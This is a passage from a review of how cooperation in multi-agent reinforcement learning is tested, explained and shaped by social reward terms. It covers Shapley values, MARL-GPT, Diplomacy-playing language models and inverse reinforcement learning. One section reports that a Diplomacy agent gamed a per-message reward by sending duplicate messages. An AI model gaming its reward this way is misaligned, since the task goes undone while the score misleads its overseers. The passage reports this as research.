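For three agents with highest Q-values of 100, 90 and 20, D is the sum of the differences between each pair, 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. A state has a Q-value gap if D exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about one starting state in ten would qualify. Their method, DisQ, runs a test episode only from starting states with a gap. Checking for a gap takes one calculation per agent, so a tester can skip unpromising cases without simulating them.

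DisQ was tested in four simulated environments, with an episode counted as a failure if its reward was among roughly the lowest 5 per cent in random testing. The clearest benefit came in a game where one agent tells another which landmark to go to. When each agent had its own network, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 episodes. DisQ, combined with a search that bred new starting states from the worst ones found so far, found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes. Some of that improvement is due to the search, but adding DisQ usually uncovered episodes with lower rewards than the search found alone.

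The method did not always help. In a coin-collecting game where the starting state barely affected the result, agents with separate networks did no worse in the episodes that DisQ selected. In one version of a landmark-covering game, DisQ combined with random testing selected episodes in which the agents did significantly better than usual.

Gross and colleagues state three assumptions: each agent has its own Q-values, the tester can read them, and the starting state affects how the episode turns out. The Q-values must also actually predict the return, which rules out methods such as VDN, whose individual terms can differ widely even when the team cooperates perfectly.

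A gap also doesn't always mean that agents are about to miscoordinate. In the earlier example where only robot B could see the crates' labels, robot B would expect 20 from a valuable crate while robot A expected the average of 15, and both forecasts would be reasonable. Conversely, two robots that each expect 10 but head for different crates will earn nothing, even though there is no gap between their forecasts. The tests measured low rewards, which Gross and colleagues point out could result from either poor coordination or one agent's poor play. A gap is therefore best used to choose which episodes to examine more closely.

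### Changing the training instead

Weis and colleagues (February 2026) looked for the origin of cooperation in the training conditions rather than the weights. Their agents were sequence models, which take the history of a game as input. Such an agent can adapt to another player during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context adaptation. Training against varied opponents encourages this, because the agent has to work out which opponent it is facing from that player's moves.

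An agent that adapts can be exploited. In a repeated version of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose one suspect always testifies if its partner testified in the previous round, but stays silent three times out of four if its partner stayed silent. The partner serves an average of 1.5 years per round if it always stays silent, 1.75 if it alternates, and 2 if it always testifies, so it does best to stay silent. The first suspect then serves an average of only 0.75 years. Game theorists call this extortion, because the partner gains by cooperating but the extorting player gains more.

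Weis and colleagues attribute cooperation to two adaptive agents learning to extort each other. Each agent pressures the other to cooperate and responds to the other's pressure. This does not require either agent to value the other's reward.

Researchers can also intervene on the learning process, rather than the finished network, by varying the training conditions. If agents stop learning to cooperate once adaptation is no longer useful, adaptation probably helped cause the cooperation. This evidence covers many training runs, so it depends less on the conventions of any one pair of agents. But it doesn't show how a particular agent recognises the player it is facing. To study that, researchers could probe the agent's activations for the other player's strategy, then patch in activations from a game against a different opponent and see whether the agent changes its moves.

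## What limits these methods as teams and tasks grow?

Some multi-agent environments contain hundreds of agents, but most published explanations of learned cooperation cover fewer than ten. An explanation that works for two agents can fail in a larger team because it takes too long to compute, needs data or labels that nobody has, gives numbers that vary too much between samples or training runs, or is too long for a person to read. Faster computers reduce the computing time but don't make the explanation easier to read.

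### Counting the groups

A team of n agents has 2ⁿ possible coalitions, including the empty one and the full team. It has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Agents | Coalitions | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 | 120 |
| 27 | 134,217,728 | 351 | 2,925 |

An exact Shapley value needs the average reward of every coalition. Since chance affects each episode, Heuillet and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per coalition in their pursuit game. At that rate, three agents need 8,000 episodes, ten need about a million, and 27 need 134 billion.

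The sampling method runs M pairs of episodes for each agent, so a team of n agents needs 2Mn episodes. With M = 1,000, that is 6,000 episodes for three agents, 20,000 for ten and 54,000 for 27. For the five productive Harvest agents, sampling took about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor, or 3.6 seconds per episode. If each episode still took 3.6 seconds with 27 agents, sampling would take 54 hours and the exact calculation would take about 15,000 years.

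Sampling makes it feasible to estimate Shapley values for large teams. But researchers can check the estimates against exact values only in small teams, where sampling saves little computation.

### Sampling error

The typical error of a sampled Shapley value is

standard error = s / √M

where s is the standard deviation of the difference in reward between paired episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The table assumes that s is 100 reward units and uses the computing times from Harvest.

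| Pairs of episodes per agent | Standard error | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 hour |
| 400 | 5 | 4 hours |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 16 hours |

When Heuillet and colleagues gave three predators different speeds, the sampled values of the two faster ones differed from the exact values by 8 per cent on average. The difference was 53 per cent for the slowest predator, because its true value was so close to zero that even a small error was a large percentage of it. Error in reward units is therefore more useful than percentage error when looking for a lazy agent.

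Each agent's contribution is harder to estimate precisely in larger teams. A reward of 450 gives five equal contributors 90 each, but it gives 27 equal contributors only about 17 each. A standard error of 10 is tolerable in the smaller team but would hide most differences between agents in the larger one. If the standard deviation of the samples stays the same, keeping the error equally small relative to each share would take about 29 times as many samples per agent, and about 157 times as many episodes for the whole team.

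Running more episodes doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, and identical agents may swap roles from one run to the next. Three agents can fill three distinct roles in 6 ways, and ten agents can fill ten in 3,628,800 ways, so researchers have to match agents by what they do before averaging their scores across runs.

### Labels and readable length

Concept layers also need more labels as the team grows. Suppose each agent estimates where every teammate is relative to its own heading. A team of three then needs 6 labels at every moment, a team of ten needs 90, and a team of 27 needs 702. That many labels would be hard to collect outside a simulator.

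QCoFr's ladders are compact, but its explanations can still be long because a reader has to look at the expanded terms. For 27 agents, there are at least 378 terms for individuals and pairs, and 3,303 once groups of three are included.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with only five marines. With ladders of depth 4, the marines form 30 groups of one to four members, and the researchers plot only the five groups with the highest weights. The other 25 might together account for a large part of the value. Their largest team had eight agents and used depth 6, which allows 246 groups, and they show no explanation for that team.

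### How large were the tests?

The table lists one prominent study for each type of method. Larger tests may exist elsewhere.

| Method | Study | Largest team | Task | Was the explanation examined at this size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Hong | 9 | StarCraft, nine against nine | Yes, though the team won only 11 per cent of battles |
| Reward by type | Iturria-Rivera and colleagues | 3 | Sharing a mobile network | Yes |
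| Shapley values | Heuillet and colleagues | 6 | Harvest | Yes, but compared with exact values only for 3 agents |
| Value decomposition | Xu and colleagues | 8 | StarCraft, eight against nine | No, only for 3 and 5 agents |
| Concept layers | Zabounidis and colleagues | 5 | Tag, five against five | Yes, by correcting concepts |
| Decision trees | Chen, Milani and colleagues | 7 | Traffic lights in Ingolstadt | Partly, with one junction's tree and no user study |
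| Task diagrams | Boggess and colleagues | 9 | Seven shared tasks | Only the diagrams' size; people answered questions about teams of four |
| Study of activations | Jiang and colleagues | 2 | Timed pokes on a grid | Yes, by ablation |

The best evidence comes from changing something and measuring the effect, but most of these tests used the smaller teams. Hong hid teammates in nine-against-nine battles, but only from the network without attention. In the other studies, the largest team tested this way had six agents. In that test, Heuillet and colleagues removed the idle member of the Harvest team.

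### MARL-GPT

Policies have grown much faster than the explanations of them. *MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Kolosov and colleagues, 2026) trained one transformer for the StarCraft benchmark SMACv2, a football simulator and POGEMA, a set of grid tasks in which robots must find paths without blocking one another. The transformer learned from recordings of expert agents: about 400 million samples from StarCraft, 100 million from football and a billion from POGEMA. Each sample records one agent at one time step. The network has only 7 million parameters, but its main training run took 161 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

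In StarCraft battles with five agents, the network won about as often as its experts or slightly more. In 11-a-side football, it won 98 per cent of matches against easy and medium opponents and 68 per cent against hard ones, where the expert won 94 per cent. The POGEMA recordings had 32 agents. On random maps, the network completed about half as many goals as a central planner that could see the whole map.

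After training on five-agent StarCraft teams, the network won 0 or 1 per cent of ten-against-ten battles, depending on the type of army. A short second round of training on 9 million samples from these larger battles raised its win rate to between 43 and 88 per cent.

Nesterova and colleagues evaluated the network's performance but did not analyse its attention weights or activations. The longer version of *MARL-GPT* (2026) reports that, in games they inspected by hand, the network often failed to attack the last remaining enemies in larger battles. Each attack action identifies an enemy by number, and some of these numbers never occurred in training, which is a plausible explanation for the failure. An easy test would be to give the surviving enemies numbers that did occur in training and see whether the agents attack them.

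Reading the attention weights would be much harder. The network has eight layers with eight heads each, and an observation can contain up to 700 inputs, such as one teammate's health. One decision by one agent could therefore involve about 31 million attention weights, compared with the six that could vary in Hong's table of roles. Each input is labeled with the agent it describes, so researchers could add up the weights by teammate, but the totals would have the same weaknesses as other attention maps.

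### Language models trained together

Few studies seem to examine the internal workings of language models trained together by reinforcement learning. The closest is the attention-blocking test that Zhang, Li and colleagues ran on the planner and the reasoner, but it doesn't show what information passes between the two agents.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer task. They trained a 235-billion-parameter language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray each other. They describe training only one policy, so the study is more about how one policy learns among other players than about how players learn together.

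The researchers ran the trained model's game transcripts through a different language model, so their method does not examine the trained model's own activations. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the second model's activations. This is a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable in the text. The researchers then looked for features that became more or less common during training.

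The analysis exposed a flaw in the reward, which gave the agent 0.02 points for each message it sent during certain phases. The agent learned to send duplicate messages, and it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. In another comparison, a feature linked to ending a phase of the game distinguished a successful training run from a failed one at step 6, while the runs' rewards did not diverge until step 9. That early warning is useful, but the evidence for it comes from just two runs.

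Other studies cover parts of the problem:

- *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models together on social dilemmas. One training method produced agents that cooperate with cooperators and defect against constant defectors. The evidence for this strategy is their payoffs against different opponents, which do not reveal how an agent recognises whom it is facing.
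- *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) decodes activations while a language model plays repeated games. It reports internal beliefs that change as the game goes on, and links irrational moves to settling on a hypothesis too early. It concerns how a model deliberates, which is a different question from what joint training changes.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of internal mechanisms come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic environments remain largely unknown. A second learning agent makes the inputs vary even more, because its messages change during training.

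### Does readability cost performance?

Poupart and colleagues expect readable designs to perform worse, especially with many agents. However, QCoFr, Grupen's concept layers and HYDRAVIPER's traffic-light trees each did at least as well as less readable networks on some tasks, which seems to contradict this.

These designs differ in how much of the system they make readable. QCoFr and Grupen's concept layers leave part of each agent's decision in an unreadable network. A small tree makes the whole policy readable, but trees did worse than networks in the navigation game, where agents had to keep track of one another.

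QCoFr also performed worse in its most readable version, which leaves out interactions between agents. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on how much of the decision has to be readable and how much the task relies on those interactions.

The comparison with other methods is slightly biased towards QCoFr, because Xu and colleagues gave all methods the same general training settings but adjusted QCoFr's depth for each battle. A result with eight agents also does not resolve the concern about much larger teams.

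### Ways to shorten the problem

One remedy is to treat groups of agents as single players. If 27 agents form nine groups of three, there are 512 coalitions of groups and 8 coalitions inside each group, or 584 in total, compared with 134 million without grouping. But someone has to find the right groups, and they may change during an episode, as the pairs did in the Stalker battle.

The available evidence is about how well these methods perform, not how well they explain cooperation. GoMARL, which learns to group agents during training, performed worst of the methods Xu and colleagues compared on SMACv2. They attribute this to slow learning caused by its changing groups. Poupart and colleagues suggest finding teams in a mixing network's weights, but this still needs to be tested experimentally.

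Another remedy is to limit the size of the interactions, as NA2Q does by stopping at pairs. This keeps the number of terms manageable, but it can give a false account of the task. Suppose a crate is so heavy that three robots must lift it together to earn 10, and any smaller number earns 0. If all eight combinations of lifting and staying are equally common, the best fit without a term for all three robots is

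Q = 1.25 − 2.5 × (number of robots lifting) + 5 × (number of pairs lifting)

When three robots lift, they form three pairs, so the formula gives 8.75, which is close to 10. But it gives each pair a bonus of 5, although two robots lifting without the third earn nothing, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the robots work in pairs.

QCoFr's results suggest that the best depth limit depends on the task. Depth 2 improved on depth 1 in two battles, while depth 6 worked best in the six-against-eight battle. In the marine battle, pairs had the highest scores at depth 2, but most of the highest scores at depth 4 went to larger groups. The teams at the two depths were trained separately, so the difference could come from their tactics as well as from the limit.

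Local explanations cover either one agent and its neighbours or a single moment. Explaining each of 27 agents with its four nearest teammates involves 32 coalitions per neighbourhood, or 864 in total. This works only if distant agents matter little, which is doubtful for traffic lights that affect one another through a chain of junctions. Explanations of single moments can also be unrepresentative, as with NA2Q's high score for the kiting Stalker.

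### Automated analysis

Computers could also do much of the work of interpreting features. Yan and colleagues had 262,000 features to consider and found that single features were often uninformative even when their descriptions were correct, so they used a language model to group features with similar descriptions. One group tracked the agent's growing habit of speaking like Napoleon.

To test the descriptions, the researchers showed judges two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. Language models did significantly better with the description for 26 of 29 groups of features, compared with 9 of 20 single features. However, the researchers chose one passage in each pair because the feature was active in it, which makes a description easier to use. A check with randomly chosen passages gave similar average gains, but they report no separate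 result for the grouped features.

People benefited less consistently from the descriptions. In a study with 32 participants, a description of the agent dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. Each description received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are uncertain. Three experts had earlier rated the grouped features 0.85 out of 1 for helpfulness on average, so descriptions that seem helpful may not improve people's accuracy.

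Yan and colleagues also gave an untrained model ten of the discovered behaviours as instructions, and its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006, which matches 20 games per condition, but they describe only ten. With ten games, the p-value would be slightly above 0.05. They acknowledge that they combined the behaviours and did not test most causal links.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also automates some of the testing. Its system proposes competing descriptions of a feature, writes prompts meant to distinguish them, and revises the descriptions based on the results. For Google's Gemma-2 models, this produced better descriptions than writing them in a single attempt. A comparable test on a trained team would have to change the game, for instance by moving a teammate or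 replacing its policy, and each test would require new episodes.

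## Can human social motives be written into an agent's reward?

Researchers can write a social motive into an agent's reward instead of looking for cooperation inside a trained network. They take an agent that would otherwise learn only from its own reward and add a term that depends on how the other agents are doing, such as a penalty for getting more reward than they do. Splitting a reward by type shows which outcomes the game already rewards, whereas a social term adds an incentive the game doesn't contain. The term is one line of arithmetic, and its number of weights doesn't grow with the number of agents. Many of these terms come from economics and psychology, where they describe people, so the trained agents can seem like models of human cooperation.

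### Envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, in 1999. In a game with N players, the utility of player i is

U(i) = r(i) − [α / (N − 1)] Σ max(r(j) − r(i), 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σ max(r(i) − r(j), 0)

Here r is a player's payoff, and both sums run over the other players j. The weight α sets the penalty for having less than others, loosely called envy, and β sets the penalty for having more, loosely called guilt. Suppose two players receive 10 and 2, and both weights are 0.5. The difference is 8, so each loses 4, leaving the richer player with a utility of 6 and the poorer player with −2.

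Guilt can change which action is best. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect whose partner stays silent serves one year for staying silent and none for testifying. Testifying leaves the suspect three years better off than the partner, so with β = 0.5 its utility is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, which is worse than the −1 for staying silent. Testifying is the worse choice here for any β above one third. But if the partner testifies, staying silent gives −3 − 1.5 = −4.5, and testifying gives −2. Each suspect now does best by matching the other, so the dilemma has become a coordination problem like the crate, in which the good outcome (both stay silent) and the bad one (both testify) are both stable.

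Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to games that last many steps. Two agents that each eat an apple, one step apart, would look unequal at both steps if the formula compared only current rewards. The researchers therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

e(t) = γλ e(t − 1) + r(t)

The product γλ sets how quickly old rewards fade. If it is 0.9, the totals after the second apple are 0.9 and 1, leaving an inequality of only 0.1. Every agent can observe everyone's running total, which is more than most players of such games would know.

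Groups of five agents played Clean Up, the game with the polluted river, and Harvest, where overpicking stops apples from growing back. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Ordinary agents failed to cooperate in either game. Guilt helped most in Clean Up, where two agents consistently cleaned the river. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one agent had the envy term. That agent fined the others when they took too much.

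Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what each game requires. Cleaning produces apples for others, so an agent with the guilt term soon learns that cleaning reduces its penalty. A fine discourages overharvesting as it happens but doesn't make cleaning more attractive. When the researchers delayed the social penalties, the benefits disappeared. The terms therefore seem to work partly by immediately signaling harm that would otherwise show up much later, and a prompt penalty unrelated to fairness might work too.

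Both solutions had drawbacks. The fines in Harvest wasted a large share of the group's reward. In Clean Up, agents with the guilt term were easy to exploit, so cooperation lasted only if most of the group had it.

### A target angle

Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how someone prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle:

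θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

U = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

If two agents receive rewards of 10 and 2, the agent with 10 has an angle of 11.3° and the agent with 2 has an angle of 78.7°. A target angle of 0° is selfish, 45° is called prosocial and 90° is called altruistic. The weight w sets the size of the penalty for deviating from the target.

These labels don't quite match the formula. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a prosocial person as maximising collective welfare and an altruistic person as maximising other people's benefit. But the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards. Two agents with 1 point each meet the 45° target as well as two agents with 100 each, and an agent with zero reward meets the 90° target if the others have any positive reward.

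McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing at a time, on Clean Up and a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score is 1 when all agents earn the same reward and 0 when one agent earns all of it.

| Population | Harvest, total reward | Harvest, equality | Clean Up, total reward | Clean Up, equality |
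|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The purely altruistic populations earned a lot of reward, but a few agents received most of it. Although every agent was trained to have less than the others, some still had to eat the apples. Most agents specialised in supporting the group and a few in collecting the reward, a split that McKee and colleagues compare to the lazy agent problem.

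They conclude that diversity helps, because the mixed populations had a higher median reward in both games. But the table doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where there were both kinds, the mixed populations did only slightly better, and the difference in Harvest was small compared with the variation between populations.

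The link between an agent's target and its behaviour is clearer. In one mixed population per game, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, kept further away from others, and cleaned more. They also tended to go to the river while apples were still in view, before the shortage began. But the agents generally behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

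### Altruism and fairness together

The unequal outcomes among altruistic agents suggest that a reward that includes concern for others may also need a term for fairness. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) argues that altruism alone can conflict with the fairness that stable cooperation requires, and proposes an objective based on proportional fairness. In its standard form, proportional fairness ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's rewards, so an even split of 6 and 6 (36) ranks above 10 and 2 (20).

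Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared online in July 2026 under a 2022 conference heading, give altruism and fairness separate settings:

u = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This α is the weight on an agent's own reward, so a lower value means more altruism. A lower ρ means more concern for fairness. With α = 0.5, an even split of 6 and 6 is always worth 6, but the value of 10 and 2 depends on ρ:

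| ρ | Value of 10 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 |
| Close to 0 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 3.3 |
| Very large negative number | 2.0 |

At ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum, so inequality does not lower its value. The paper says this happens at ρ = 0, but the formula contradicts that. The agents apply the formula to their expected returns, whereas the fading totals are based on recent rewards.

Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean Up, in which cleaning fails half the time. With the combined term, both agents became regular cleaners in 9 of 10 training runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity aversion. When agents were trained on the pair's average reward, one always cleaned while the other ate, and the pair earned about 42 per cent less than pairs with the combined term. The combined term had a smaller advantage in the normal version, where it produced two cleaners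 in 6 runs, compared with 3 for inequity aversion.

Further experiments changed one setting at a time. More altruism led to more cleaning, but at the extreme, rewards and work became very uneven, as with the 90° populations. More concern for fairness divided the work more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest, altruism prevented overharvesting, while fairness made little difference because rewards were already nearly equal. These tests suggest that the two settings affect behaviour separately. The overall comparison in Harvest is weaker evidence because all methods used the same single random seed.

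Wei and colleagues chose their settings by searching for good results, and the resulting motives would be odd in a person. In Clean Up, α was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2. An agent with these settings values an even split of 6 each at 6, but values getting 2 while its partner gets 10 at 6.5. The agents also tended not to punish free-riders, although the researchers note that punishment is important for cooperation among people.

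### Does a term that works describe people?

All three approaches increased cleaning in Clean Up, so we cannot tell which motive people have by checking which term produces cooperation. Cooperation shows only that the motive would be sufficient for agents that learn this way. People might clean the river for other reasons, such as habit, reputation or fear of a fine.

The weights don't carry over from agents to people either. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a β of 0.05 would change nothing. But in the longer games, an agent is penalized repeatedly for the same advantage while the running total fades. If the total shrinks by 10 per cent per step, one unmatched apple reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5 in all. A weight estimated from people's choices in a one-off experiment therefore means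 something different from the same number in a trained agent.

Hughes and colleagues compared their agents' behaviour with findings about people. In the Dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. A selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 per cent. The researchers built three small games with buttons that give away an agent's own apples, create extra apples for the other agent, or destroy the other agent's apples. Agents with the guilt term pressed the two generous buttons significantly more often than selfish agents did. Agents with the envy term pressed the destructive button when the other agent had started with more.

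This is consistent with inequity aversion in people, but other motives predict much of the same behaviour. An agent that values others' rewards would also create free apples for them, and an agent that wants to win would also destroy a richer rival's apples. To separate envy from competitiveness, researchers could offer the destructive button to the player who is ahead, since a competitive player would still have a reason to press it and an envious one would not.

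### Inferring motives from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction from ordinary training. It starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same act. Suppose passing an onion to a partner costs a cook 2 points' worth of time. The cook might do it for any of three reasons:

- Kindness: the cook gives the partner's gain a weight of 0.6.
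- Self-interest: passing the onion also clears counter space, which is worth 2.4 to the cook.
- Strategy: the partner will later return a favour worth 2.4.

With a partner who gains 4 points from the onion and returns favours, passing it is worth 0.4 to the cook in every case. Other partners reveal the difference:

| Motive | Partner gains 4, returns favours | Partner gains 1, returns favours | Partner gains 4, never returns favours |
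|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | 0.4, passes | −1.4, keeps | 0.4, passes |
| Self-interest | 0.4, passes | 0.4, passes | 0.4, passes |
| Strategy | 0.4, passes | 0.4, passes | −2, keeps |

More recordings with the first partner would never settle the question, however many there were.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that each agent i in a group of n has an intrinsic reward r(i), which covers what it cares about for itself, and an altruism level λ(i):

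R(i) = r(i) + [λ(i) / (n − 1)] × sum of the other members' intrinsic rewards

An agent with altruism level λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ gains when others lose. If researchers observe only one group, the intrinsic rewards remain ambiguous even if they know every altruism level. If they observe each agent in two groups that differ enough, they can recover the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The groups differ enough when the probabilities of what follows each action satisfy a rank condition, which in practice means that changing an agent's teammates has to change the consequences of its actions. One extra agent can provide the necessary groups. For example, three cooks who work in pairs can form three different pairs.

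The theorem relies on several other assumptions:

- The agents know one another's intrinsic rewards.
- Each agent has the same altruism level towards everybody.
- Each agent responds sensibly to the others, choosing better actions more often but with some randomness.

The second assumption excludes people who are kinder to friends than to strangers. The model also only partly accounts for strategy, because its agents act on the current state. An agent can return a favour only if the state includes a record of it.

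Villin and Dimitrakakis's main method relaxes the third assumption. It first estimates which policies could have produced the recordings, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to sensible responses. In randomly generated three-player games, with the total number of recordings held constant, its error for altruism was 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one, where random guessing scores 1. Another of their methods had an error of only 0.059 with one group, perhaps because it assumes exactly the type of behaviour that generated the recordings.

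They also simulated three slightly antisocial cooks who work in pairs in a kitchen based on Overcooked. Their main method recovered the cooks' rewards well enough to build new partners at any chosen altruism level, from very hostile to very generous. With an existing method that used only one pair, raising the new partner's intended altruism did not help the other cook and sometimes left that cook worse off, as can happen when a partner meant to be kind is built on a wrong estimate of what the other cook wants.

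All of these recordings came from artificial agents that follow the assumed formula. The experiments show that the method can recover such a formula when agents follow it, but they don't test whether people's motives have this form.

### Learning from people who share onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of people playing a version of Overcooked in which each cook has a separate score. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Participants started on the side of the kitchen where the onions were close to the stove. They could leave an onion on a bridge for the cook on the other side, who had to walk further, but this took time from their own cooking. Participants didn't know that the other cook, which asked for help, was a program.

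In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered on average, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers controlled for gender, but it was much smaller than the variation within each group. It was not significant in later rounds. Men shared more than women, and this difference was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups.

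In the second round, participants switched to the harder side, and the program helped some of them, chosen at random. Those who received help shared significantly more when they returned to the easier side, while the others shared about as much as before. Because the choice was random, the help probably caused the increase. People may have been repaying a favour or copying what they had seen, but in either case the amount they shared was not a fixed trait.

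Oliveira and colleagues learned a reward function from 2,958 short recordings of the first round, each running from when a participant picked up an onion to when they put it down. A neural network assigned a reward to each situation based on features the researchers chose, such as whether an onion was on the bridge. The method repeatedly trained an agent on this reward, compared the situations the agent reached with those people reached, and adjusted the reward to reduce the difference. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward learned from Latino participants and 0.08 in the one learned from White participants.

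These numbers are easy to read, but they don't measure altruism alone. Participants received the same pay however many soups they delivered, so some may have cared little about their scores. Someone who values an onion in their own pot at 0.5 and one in the other cook's hands at 0.135 would also get a scaled value of 0.27, without caring more about the other cook. Sharing could reflect fairness towards a cook on the harder side or a habit of answering requests for help. The recordings also lacked the variety of partners that Villin and Dimitrakakis require. The training data for the two groups had different proportions of men and women, which may account for part of the difference between the learned rewards.

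Oliveira and colleagues then used the two values in a new game, where an agent with a regular income can donate money to a poorer one. They replaced "onion" with "resource" by hand. The agent with the value of 0.27 donated more often than the one with 0.08, which is unsurprising because its reward for the other agent having money was more than three times as large. No people played this game, so the result is only a prediction about the two groups.

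The researchers suggest testing it with Latino and White participants, and they give a reason it might fail. In an earlier study, Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If changing the description can change how much people give, a value learned from onions may not predict what the same people do with money.

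## Do learned agents cooperate the way people do?

No people played the game about donating money, but other researchers have given people and trained agents the same task, with mixed results. In Clean Up, agents with a reputation term in their reward responded to anonymity much as groups of people did. In a hunting game, agents that shared a reward did worse as the number of prey grew, while people did better.

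Agents can resemble people in several respects, and the studies don't all test the same one:

- Outcomes match if agents score about as well as people, or if the same change to the task raises or lowers both scores.
- Behaviour matches if agents earn their scores in the same way as people, for instance by taking turns.
- Mechanisms match if the same kind of process produces the behaviour.
- Agents work well with people if mixed teams succeed, whether or not the agents resemble people otherwise.

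For example, the two robots that always go to the left crate could match two people in outcome and behaviour but not in mechanism, if the people settled on that crate by watching each other. Either robot would fail with a human partner who goes right.

### Reputation in Clean Up

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) had people play Clean Up, the game with the polluted river. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment and numbers with a partly different interpretation.

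The game was a dilemma for the participants. Those who cleaned for one step more than their group's average collected about one apple fewer than the average. But when a group cleaned for one more step per person, each member collected about 3.7 more apples.

An experimenter can't change how much someone dislikes inequality in an hour, but can easily change whether players recognise one another. The researchers therefore gave their agents a concern for reputation, which should depend on being recognised:

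reward = points from the game − α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is a running total of the agent's recent cleaning, and c̄ is the group's average. Each step of cleaning adds 1 to the total, which shrinks by 3 per cent per step. The formula has the same form as inequity aversion, with cleaning in place of reward. Typical weights were α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, so the penalty for falling behind the group is 15 times the penalty for getting ahead of it by the same amount.

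In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people saw only their own bar. For the agents, the researchers added heavy noise to the information about cleaning.

The 120 participants played in 24 groups of five, with seven rounds in each condition. The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition and also tested them in groups of five. A territoriality score of 1 means that members cleaned entirely separate parts of the river.

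| Average per round | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Group reward | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Each of the four measures moved in the same direction in people as in agents, and every change was statistically significant. The raw totals aren't comparable because people played longer rounds in which apples grew back faster. Anonymous groups of people still cleaned 85 per cent as much as identifiable ones and earned 80 per cent as much, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the human result when they write that anonymity destroys cooperation.

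### Turn-taking

Hughes and colleagues say a model should reproduce two findings about people: they cooperate when they can identify each other and track contributions, and they cooperate less when they can't. Their agents reproduce both, but this is weak evidence for the model because the noise in the anonymous condition affects exactly the information the reputation term uses.

Turn-taking is more informative, since it isn't part of the reward and the players could have divided the river into territories instead. Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Matrix*, point out that taking turns involves trust and reciprocity, while territories involve boundaries and property rights.

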